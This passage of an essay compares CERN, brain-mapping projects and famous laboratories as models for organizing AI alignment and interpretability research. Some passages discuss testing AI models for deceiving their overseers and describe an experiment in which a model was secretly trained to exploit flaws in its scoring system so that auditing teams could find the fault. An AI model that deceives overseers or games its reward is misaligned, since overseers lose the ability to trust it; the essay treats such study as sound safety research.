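The Higgs papers came out quickly because the collaborations put so many people on them, but an ordinary analysis often takes more than a year to go from data to publication, since researchers must answer each round of comments from colleagues. Companies replace AI models every few months, so alignment researchers who followed the same process could finish reviewing a study after the model it examined had gone out of use.

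Credit is a bigger problem for young researchers. ATLAS and CMS list their authors alphabetically and include people who maintained the detector but didn't work on the result. In 2015 they published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. A hiring committee can't tell from such a list what a candidate did, so it has to rely on letters from senior colleagues. Alignment researchers often get their first job because of a single first-author paper, so a facility that copied CERN's author lists might struggle to recruit them.

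Everyone at the LHC also depends on one machine. Nine days after it first circulated beams in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets, and the ring stood idle for over a year. It is now idle again for an upgrade that will take four years, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026). Teams will dismantle 1.2 kilometers of the accelerator to install new equipment, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider is embarking on its most ambitious upgrade yet*. Physicists have plenty of recorded collisions left to analyze, but a doctoral student who starts today may finish before the collider produces new ones. An AI facility could avoid most of this risk by spreading its chips over several sites.

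### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Some proposals are for safety research alone. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international "AI Safety Project" with enough computing power and access to advanced AI models to do work that universities can't. Of the proposals, it is the closest to a shared safety facility, meaning an institution that pools computing power, AI models and staff from several countries or companies for safety research. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how AI models are trained.

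Other people want to put the most capable AI models themselves under joint control. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a growing coalition of companies and countries develop advanced AI together for civilian use and eventually overtake everyone else. Under his "5-4-5 Plan," members would first reach level 5 security, the highest on a scale from the research organization RAND, so that even a powerful state could not steal a model's weights. Then they would work out how to reach the highest level of safety, which he numbers 4. They would wait until then to build AI systems far beyond human ability and distribute the benefits.

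He gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher may now work for different companies, so each can help only one project. Companies at similar levels of capability also can't slow down without falling behind, whereas a single project with a long lead could take its time when a safety problem appeared. The second reason is stronger, but only if the coalition is far ahead. An early coalition of two companies might be just another competitor, one that spends more time on coordination.

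In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, take in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Governments would encourage countries to take part by controlling access to the most advanced chips. His plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. He estimates that by 2030 a leading AI model might need a 5-gigawatt data center and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He concedes that his institutions would make much less sense if this trend broke.

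Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a looser version in mind. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January asked him if he would support a pause in building bigger AI models, provided that all the other companies agreed. "I think so," he said. He went on to describe an international equivalent of CERN, where leading scientists would take the last steps to human-level AI together, with help from philosophers, economists and others. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment." The journalist Robert Wright pointed out that promising to pause if everyone else does is easy when nobody expects them to.

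### Europe's version

In Brussels, proposals for a "CERN for AI" are usually meant to help Europe catch up with American and Chinese companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN." *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports that Europe's eight shared public supercomputers had about 32,000 specialized AI chips, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million. It proposes spending €30 billion to €35 billion over three years on computing infrastructure, which is roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay for CERN.

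The think tank followed this with a design for the institution, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which borrows less from CERN than its title suggests. Program directors would award grants with the freedom ARPA gives its managers, while in-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security. A board of member states, advised by two expert panels, would have final control. The first members would be European countries and close partners such as Canada.

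Safety is one of the plan's aims, alongside hardware, commercial applications and scientific discovery. Petropoulos and colleagues expect funding to shift toward work that produces quick results, so they would reserve at least 25 percent of computing power and staff spending for foundational work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. With a budget of €30 billion, that would be €7.5 billion, far more than any government now spends on alignment. But the rest of the institution would be building more capable AI models, and Europe would have one more developer competing to build them.

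European governments have since started several smaller efforts. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan to invest €200 billion of public and private money in AI. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quoted Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, who called the amount for the CERN-like partnership "very promising" but asked where the sites would be and how they would be run. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that CERN's founders had wanted more than shared resources.

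In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories," very large computing centers for training AI models, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). In October the European Commission launched RAISE, which collects donated resources for scientists who use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first donors. Like the Genesis Mission in the United States, RAISE supports science done with AI, not alignment research.

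The closest thing to a shared laboratory so far is the European Future AI Initiative, a nonprofit research laboratory that will follow open science principles. The European Commission and seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, launched it on December 2, 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) reports more than €1 billion in initial funding. Founding private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, which is about what France alone pays to CERN. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

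The countries also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours a year on public supercomputers, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. As Juijn and colleagues noted, xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. The Élysée describes the laboratory's job as research too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities, and hopes it will keep talented people in Europe and produce new companies. Some alignment research fits that description well, but whether the laboratory does any will depend on the people who choose its first projects.

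### What a shared safety facility would inherit

CERN provides particle collisions free of charge to physicists whose proposals its committees approve. The physicists bring their own instruments, students and salaries. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 staff and serves more than 10,000 visiting scientists. A shared AI safety facility could give researchers outside AI companies the same kind of access to computing power, which most of them now lack.

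A shared safety facility may find it easier to get computing power than access to the most capable AI models. Anyone with enough money can rent chips, but only a handful of companies have those models, and only they know how they trained them. CERN produces its own collisions and needs nobody's permission to study them. A safety facility would have to get access to companies' models and training methods through contracts or laws, or train its own models and accept that they would be less capable.

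A shared AI safety facility's equipment would also age much faster than CERN's. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which began operating in 1959, still feeds protons to the LHC. Chips bought in 2027 would be poor value within five years, so the facility would need a large budget every year instead of one large grant at the start. A treaty with scaled contributions suits that need better than a philanthropist's gift.

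Independent replication is probably the practice most worth copying. Suppose a company reports that a new training method stops its AI models from deceiving people. Two teams at the facility could each train a model with the method and look for deception in their own way. One might question its model in thousands of staged situations while the other searched its model's internal workings. Each team would set its criteria in advance, as CMS did, and neither would see the other's findings until it had finished.

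If both teams found nothing, the company's claim would be more credible. If only one found deception, the other team's test would have a flaw that somebody could then fix. The teams' methods would have to differ as much as the liquid argon and crystal detectors at CERN. This is hard to achieve now that AI agents do so much research. If both teams used agents built on the same AI model to write their tests and grade the answers, they could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

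The ATLAS and CMS arrangement is also easier to start than a treaty. A dozen universities, nonprofits and government institutes could, without any parliament's approval, sign a memorandum promising people and computing power to a common set of experiments. They would need someone whose reputation made the others want to keep their promises, and an experiment that no member could do alone.

### What it would not inherit

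CERN's physicists compete with one another, but no member of its ATLAS experiment has ever been a publicly traded company. A company that lent its newest AI model to a shared facility would be showing it to people who might later work for a rival. AI companies already keep much of their research from one another, and they would cooperate only if the facility protected their secrets. That protection would reduce the openness that makes CERN attractive.

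Secrecy would also be necessary for safety. CERN publishes its results and has released large amounts of its collision data because they are hard to misuse. A facility that held the weights of a very capable AI model would have to guard them, and its most alarming findings could show others how to cause harm. Brundage wants the collaboration's existence and decisions to be public but its weights secure. He would also test a rule, similar to the Manhattan Project's, that limits which staff know which training secrets. He has doubts about the rule, since applying it too widely could make outsiders distrust the project.

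Before the LHC started, some people feared its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's scientists convincingly replied that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. There is no comparable record of safe encounters with systems more capable than humans.

Physicists also knew the LHC would find something, so governments could spend billions on it knowing that it would settle an important question. In the Standard Model without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability that certain particles scatter off one another grows with energy and exceeds 100 percent at around a trillion electronvolts. That is impossible, so either the Higgs boson or something else had to appear within the LHC's reach.

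Alignment research has no theory that guarantees a discovery. In that respect it is more like the LHC's work since the Higgs boson was found in 2012. Physicists hoped the collider would also find the extra particles that several popular theories predicted, but it has found no new fundamental particle since. They don't know whether the theories are wrong or the particles are too heavy for the collider to produce. Similarly, if a safety facility found no deception in an AI model, the model might not be deceptive, or the tests might be too weak to detect it.

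The LHC also took about 25 years. Physicists discussed it seriously in 1984, the Council approved it in 1994, and the first collisions came in 2009. An AI facility could use existing chips and buildings, so it need not take that long. But even the European laboratory, which avoided most of the formalities of a treaty, will open only about a year before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

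### Antitrust law

Governments founded CERN, so its members had no reason to worry about competition law, but AI companies do. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit what competitors produce. An agreement between AI companies to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit production.

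On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

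The subscribers have to prove an agreement. US courts usually want more than evidence that rivals said similar things or behaved alike, and executives who publicly call for a slowdown may only be hoping that others will follow. But if the companies did agree, arguing that they acted for safety might not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

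Antitrust law is more lenient toward joint research. Since 1984, a federal law has told courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of a joint project face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. A facility where companies helped to develop tests for deception would therefore carry a fairly small legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any special exemption. The risk would be considerably higher if the companies also promised that nobody would release a model until the tests were ready, or if they agreed to the joint pause that Scott Alexander defends.

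Antitrust officials have good reasons to be suspicious even of research on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing over them, so that no company would develop better equipment and force the others to install it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could use a shared facility the same way, by agreeing that a cheap safety method was good enough and not pursuing better ones.

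An outside director, published results, and letting governments instead of the companies decide what the facility studies would all make this harder. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for a facility that does only research, but Brundage's proposed merger of the leading companies would almost certainly need a new law.

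### Whether treaties and inspectors should come first

Some campaigners for binding international limits on AI consider the idea of a shared facility a distraction. They think AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another laboratory would not supply. In their view, the most helpful version would be a pause in which the leading companies merged their projects, but they don't expect company leaders ever to agree to that. They expect politicians to fund a new European laboratory instead, two or three generations behind the leaders and with no power over anyone.

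They would rather have governments agree on "red lines," things no developer may do, and then set up a body to check compliance. Their example of such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They also note that the ozone treaties followed this order, with a general agreement in 1985 and firm limits on chemicals two years later.

The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and guard against misuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections compulsory for most countries, came eleven years later. Governments first joined an agency that offered them benefits. Belfield uses this as a model for an AI agency that would both share the benefits of AI and inspect data centers. He treats the joint project and the inspectors as parts of one system.

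Supporters of a shared facility also answer that inspectors would need reliable ways to test for safety. A treaty could ban the release of AI models that deceive their overseers, but no test can yet reliably show that a model doesn't do this. Petropoulos and colleagues cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. Brundage adds that nobody knows how skeptical outsiders could verify a system's safety without learning secrets that would let them copy it.

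A red line on computing power would be easier to check than one on deception. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data center. If a chip returns the solution late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip was computing. Governments could agree on such a rule without waiting for a new laboratory, though engineers would still have to make the chips hard to tamper with.

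The critics are right about Europe's newly launched laboratory, at least as a safety measure. Its sponsors want European companies and talent, and they have given it about a tenth of the chips that xAI had two years ago. But the critics' objection doesn't apply to a smaller facility that only tested AI models and developed methods for inspectors. Such a facility wouldn't be trying to catch up with anyone, and treaty inspectors would need its results.

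## Connectomics and brain mapping as precedents for interpretability

Interpretability researchers are trying to make it useful to look inside an AI model, for example to learn whether it deceives its overseers, rather than only question it. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. A brain is also a large network of simple parts, and its behavior depends on how those parts connect. Neuroscientists have finished a few maps of such networks, and these projects are natural precedents for organizing interpretability on a large scale.

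Connectomics and interpretability start with very different materials. To map a brain, neuroscientists have to cut it into thousands of slices, photograph each one under an electron microscope and work out which gray outline belongs to which cell. The developers of an AI model already have the equivalent of the finished map, because the model's weights give the strength of every connection between its artificial neurons. They can also record every activation, the number a neuron produces while the model reads a particular text, and rerun the same text as often as they like. These exact measurements are easy to get, but developers still have to find out what they mean.

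### A worm, mapped by hand

In 1963 the biologist Sydney Brenner asked a colleague in Berkeley for a culture of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimeter long. Brenner had helped to work out how genes carry information, and now he wanted to know how they build a nervous system. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he needed an animal that behaved in interesting ways and bred easily, with a nervous system small enough to describe completely. The worm has 302 neurons, while the fruit fly, with about 100,000, seemed too complex.

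Nichol Thomson, a technician in Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge, England, cut worms into extremely thin slices and photographed them. In 1969 Brenner hired John White, who had just finished a physics degree, to trace the neurons by computer. The computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, and the system never worked well enough. White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced the neurons by hand instead. They wrote a colored number on each neuron in large prints of the photographs and followed it from slice to slice. When two tracks turned out to be branches of one neuron, they erased one set of numbers and wrote in the other.

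Their manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984, fifteen years after White began. It was 450 pages long, 350 pages over the limit, and the society had to find extra money before it published the map in 1986. The map recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses (contacts through which one neuron signals another), 2,000 contacts with muscles and 600 electrical junctions. Emmons gives no figure for the cost of the research, but only a few people did the tracing. The Medical Research Council funded the laboratory and let it work without periodic reviews.

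Brenner's group sent its findings to other laboratories before publication. Years later, biologists learned to make neurons glow in living worms, checked the group's map against them, and found one tracing error.

### Many hands on one fly

Mapping the worm's nervous system had taken so much labor that for years nobody tried to map another whole one. By 2018 computers could do most of the tracing. That year Davi Bock's laboratory released 21 million images of one female fruit fly's brain. Sebastian Seung's group at Princeton built an AI model that turned the images into three-dimensional pieces of neurons. The model often broke one neuron into fragments or fused two together, so in 2019 Seung and Mala Murthy started a consortium called FlyWire to correct its mistakes.

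*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the finished map of the fly brain has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. People made about 3 million corrections, which took an average of 79 seconds each. That comes to some 66,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person. Seung estimated that the job would have taken almost 50,000 person-years without AI, according to Princeton University's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain*.

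Laboratories joined because they could use the unfinished map in their own research. They mostly corrected the neurons they were studying, and paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. Volunteers also helped, starting with the hundred best players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons. The system recorded who made each correction, so contributors could get credit for specific work, which CERN's long author lists don't allow. The scientific paper puts the number of laboratories involved at more than 50, while Princeton puts it at more than 146. Public agencies, Google and private donors shared the cost, but Dorkenwald and colleagues give no total.

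The consortium also required newcomers to practice on a copy of the data and pass a test before they could edit the real map. Later, expert reviewers rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons mixed with others that looked suspicious, without knowing which were which. By volume, the earlier version scored 99.2 percent against the reviewed one. Because the project was open, three members caught a different kind of mistake. They noticed that an asymmetric part of the brain was on the wrong side, and it turned out that the microscope images were mirror-reversed.

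### A cubic millimeter of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government started a $100 million program to get something close to that, according to The New York Times (2025). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, paid for the program, called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). More than 100 scientists took part.

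*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how three institutions divided the work. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston showed videos to a mouse and recorded about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where staff cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the path of every neuron that crossed the gap. Five electron microscopes then imaged the slices for about six months. Seung's group at Princeton aligned the images and traced the cells by computer.

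The result covers more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and anyone can download it. Much of it is still uncorrected, even though people have made over a million corrections. The computer traces axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's output, less reliably than the branches that receive input. Even so, 94 corrected axons gave researchers almost 70,000 output synapses to study. They found early on that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

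IARPA also hoped to find the brain's methods of computation and use them to improve machine learning. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at the National Institutes of Health, writes in the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that after ten years the answer to whether AI can learn from the brain is "closer to 'yes.'" He expects the work to inform AI models but doesn't name one that it has improved. AI improved enormously over the same decade, mostly by other means. So MICrONS delivered the map it promised but has not yet achieved IARPA's purpose in funding it.

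The next goal is to map a whole mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger. The BRAIN Initiative is paying for this work, but Congress cut its funding by 40 percent in 2024 and by another 20 percent in 2025.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union launched the far more ambitious Human Brain Project with a promise of €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly brain that FlyWire mapped. Many neuroscientists thought the goal far-fetched.

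In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of its research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter to the European Commission protesting that the project was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. Markram blamed a dispute over money and said some neuroscientists weren't ready to unite behind a single vision.

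An independent committee told the project to state its goals more clearly and restore the cognitive research. In February 2015 the board of directors replaced the three-person committee with a larger one. The leadership changed several more times before 2020.

The Human Brain Project received €607 million and ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. According to the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, more than 500 researchers in 19 countries had worked on it. They produced over 3,000 publications, an atlas of about 200 brain regions, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools. One group used the project's tools in a trial that tests whether computer models of individual patients' brains can improve epilepsy surgery.

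Opinions of the Human Brain Project differ widely. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the verdict of an expert panel appointed by the European Commission as strongly positive, but EBRAINS is an offshoot of the project. Yves Frégnac, a scientist inside the project, told *Nature* that he didn't see the brain, only bits of it. David Hansel, who was outside it, said it had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was, basically, "to understand the brain."

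Hansel's complaint suggests the clearest difference between the Human Brain Project and the mapping projects. A person correcting the fly map decided whether an outline in one slice continued into the next, and a second person could look at the same images and disagree. The Human Brain Project had no similar way to check whether proposed research would help to "understand the brain," so its laboratories argued over what to include. EBRAINS, the part of the project that even outsiders praised, consists of shared data and tools. The comparison is a little unfair because the map makers chose much easier targets, though choosing an achievable target was a large part of their skill.

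The Human Brain Project's vague goal probably helped it win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have been funded without some "ridiculously ambitious goal." Advocates of a big push to understand AI models will be tempted to set such goals for the same reason.

### Whether a map brings understanding

The worm's map did explain some behavior. A worm moves forward when touched near the tail and backs away when touched on the head. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston picked out likely touch neurons by their shape and position, killed them with a laser, and stroked the worms with an eyebrow hair. The worms no longer responded. Chalfie and Sulston could then trace the path from the touch cells to the neurons that drive movement.

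The worm's head was much harder because its neurons have so many connections that a signal can get from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. The photographs also didn't show whether a connection excites the next neuron or quiets it, and neurons can influence one another at a distance through hormones. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many worm neurons are still unknown nearly four decades after the map appeared.

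Missing information might explain all of that. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502, mapped its 3,510 main transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

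Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might destroy part of a brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Some 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for only one. Those 186 carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them controlled brightness directly. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These results came nowhere near an engineering student's understanding of how a processor fetches an instruction and carries it out.

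"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that its test has limits, including that a chip isn't a brain. Jonas and Kording simulated only the first seconds of each game, and they deliberately didn't write simple programs to exercise one part of the chip at a time, because neuroscientists can't do that to an animal. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They still saw value in the map, because without it they would have had no simulation to experiment on.

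As soon as a model finishes training, interpretability researchers have a complete map and a perfect simulation of it, as Jonas and Kording had of the chip. One of their standard techniques, disabling a part to see what breaks, is also the same. Interpretability researchers can choose any input, so they can run the controlled experiments that Jonas and Kording went without. But nobody designed the network from a diagram, so no engineer can tell them whether their explanations are right.

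### What counts as a part

A neuron in an AI model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and pictures of cats, so a list of neurons makes a poor parts list. Many researchers have looked for better parts with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model. The tool learns a large set of fixed patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and describes x as a mixture of them,

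x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each fᵢ is zero or positive and measures how strongly a pattern is present. Training makes two quantities small together, the squared error of this approximation and λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). The penalty λ pushes most of the f's to zero, so that a few patterns describe each x. Researchers call the patterns features and hope that each one means something to a person.

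In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers strongly amplified the feature, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

The animal determines how many neurons a brain map contains, which is 139,255 for the fly mapped by FlyWire, but researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has. Anthropic's team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. Which features an autoencoder learns also depends on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same AI model, changing only the random starting point, and in one case just 30 percent of the features matched. Maps of two different flies matched much more closely. FlyWire and an earlier partial map, made with different microscopes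 and software, largely matched in the number of cells of each type and in the strong connections.

Feature maps are also incomplete. OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the model's activations with the map's approximations, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The fly map has gaps too, since the team attached only 45 percent of the receiving ends of synapses to a known neuron. But the team could show that the missing ones rarely hid a strong connection, and nobody can yet show that the gaps in a feature map are similarly minor.

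### Shared tools for interpretability

Interpretability has acquired some of the shared infrastructure that FlyWire had. The engineer Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as an online game in which players described artificial neurons, much as Eyewire's players had traced biological ones. It grew into a public website where anyone can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it most and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change. Google DeepMind played a role similar to that of Bock's laboratory. In 2024 it released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which few universities could have afforded to train, and Neuronpedia put them online.

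AI models write most of the descriptions, and checking them is harder than checking a traced neuron. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. To grade each description, GPT-4 used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a new text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The test is useful because a description that merely sounds right can fail it. But a low score can mean either that the description is bad or that the neuron has no simple meaning.

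In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a much larger interpretability effort. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, and compared the tool he had in mind to a brain scan. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on the subject and invited neuroscientists to switch fields, but he proposed no joint project. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that rivals who disliked this should invest in it themselves. That may well raise spending, but companies that expect an advantage from their tools have less reason to share them.

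### Doubts about the aim

In "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that large AI models are complex systems, like weather or brains, which nobody understands by following each part. They doubted that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could be faithful to a model that can take up a terabyte. They wrote that more than a decade of work to explain models from the bottom up had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study and adjust patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty.

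Their argument about size is strong against trying to understand a whole model at once, but weaker against narrower aims. Chalfie and Sulston explained how the worm reacts to touch while most of its nervous system was still not understood, and an inspector might only need to know whether a model is hiding something. The brain scan Amodei describes is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott want than the argument suggests, since a doctor can find a tumor on a scan without knowing how the patient thinks.

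Some specialists had already lowered their aims. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a much simpler method called a linear probe, and it made the autoencoder work a lower priority. A linear probe learns from labeled examples which combination of activations goes with a harmful request, without trying to name the model's parts. That December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues recommended that interpretability researchers choose problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and measure progress on concrete tasks instead of aiming at complete explanations. At about the same time, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal because he thought real understanding was more likely than a trick tuned to one task to remain useful when companies change how they build AI models.

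### A deliverable like the connectome

A complete list of features is probably the wrong goal for interpretability for now, even though it is the obvious counterpart to a connectome. Two teams working in good faith could each complete the list and disagree about most of the entries.

A test of detection would be easier to judge. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, one team secretly trained an AI model to exploit known mistakes in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. An organizer could find out by giving some teams the tools and others only the data, but the answer would apply only to planted faults.

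A full explanation of one small network would be closer in spirit to Brenner's worm. Nanda and colleagues explained a tiny one in 2023. They had trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, and found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle. It then combined the angles with the rule from school trigonometry,

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

A full turn around the circle brings an angle back to its start, just as the remainder returns to zero at 113. The network still gave the right answers when the researchers deleted everything their explanation didn't use. Passing this test is much harder than giving a plausible description, and confirming the result doesn't require an engineer.

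A shared project could try this on a small open language model that many groups agree to study, the way biologists agreed on the worm. It would settle on a list of things the model can do, such as closing a quotation mark or remembering a name, and ask for an explanation of each. Outsiders would then use the explanations to predict the effects of removing particular parts, before seeing any results. AI agents could propose most of the explanations, and people would concentrate on the failures. As at FlyWire, the project would have to pay people to work on the dull cases, because researchers will choose the ones that make good papers.

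A company might have little direct use for an explanation of such a small model, and larger models may work differently. But the tools built to explain it could be reused on other models. Engineers developed much of FlyWire's software for MICrONS, a mouse brain project, and the fly map was finished before the mouse map.

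## Survivorship bias and monopoly money in the record of famous labs

People who look to history for a way to organize research usually start with laboratories that succeeded, such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, and look for what they had in common. This leads to survivorship bias, because the lessons come from the successes that people remember while nobody counts the failures. It is also hard to tell how much Bell Labs' methods contributed to its success, because AT&T could pay for research in a way that almost no other company could.

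### A hundred imaginary laboratories

Suppose a country has 100 laboratories. Eighty let researchers choose their own problems and 20 do not. Freedom makes no difference to success, and 5 percent of each kind become famous. A historian who studies only the five famous laboratories will find that four of them gave researchers freedom, and may well recommend it, even though it would not make a laboratory more likely to succeed.

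In another hypothetical country, 50 of the 100 laboratories give researchers freedom, and it helps a great deal. Four of those 50 become famous, compared with one of the other 50.

| | Freedom makes no difference | Freedom helps |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with freedom | 80 | 50 |
| Famous ones among them | 4 (5%) | 4 (8%) |
| Laboratories without freedom | 20 | 50 |
| Famous ones among them | 1 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

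Both countries have the same five famous laboratories, four with freedom and one without. The difference lies in the other 95, which nobody writes books about. If F stands for laboratories with freedom and N for those without, then

famous F / famous N = (all F / all N) × (success rate of F / success rate of N).

The left side is 4 in both countries, from 4 × 1 in the first and 1 × 4 in the second. A funder wants to know the last term, and can work it out only from a list of all the laboratories of the period, including the ones that closed, that records how each was run.

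Jerker Denrell, who studied organizations at Stanford, made the same point to his students with the absurd example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies, where the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over skeptics. Denrell thought that people also need both qualities "in order to fail spectacularly."

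Denrell argues that risky strategies tend to end either very well or very badly, so the most successful organizations will include many that took big risks, even if the average risk-taker did worse than a cautious rival. Research freedom may well work this way. The biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded for long terms wrote more highly cited papers than their peers and also more flops. A laboratory run the same way would be more likely to become famous, but also more likely to produce nothing.

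Outcomes also change how people describe a decision. Denrell observed that people call a choice visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it doesn't. Kelly's physicists spent two years on the wrong amplifier, and admirers call this patience because the physicists ended up with the transistor.

### Laboratories that few people copy

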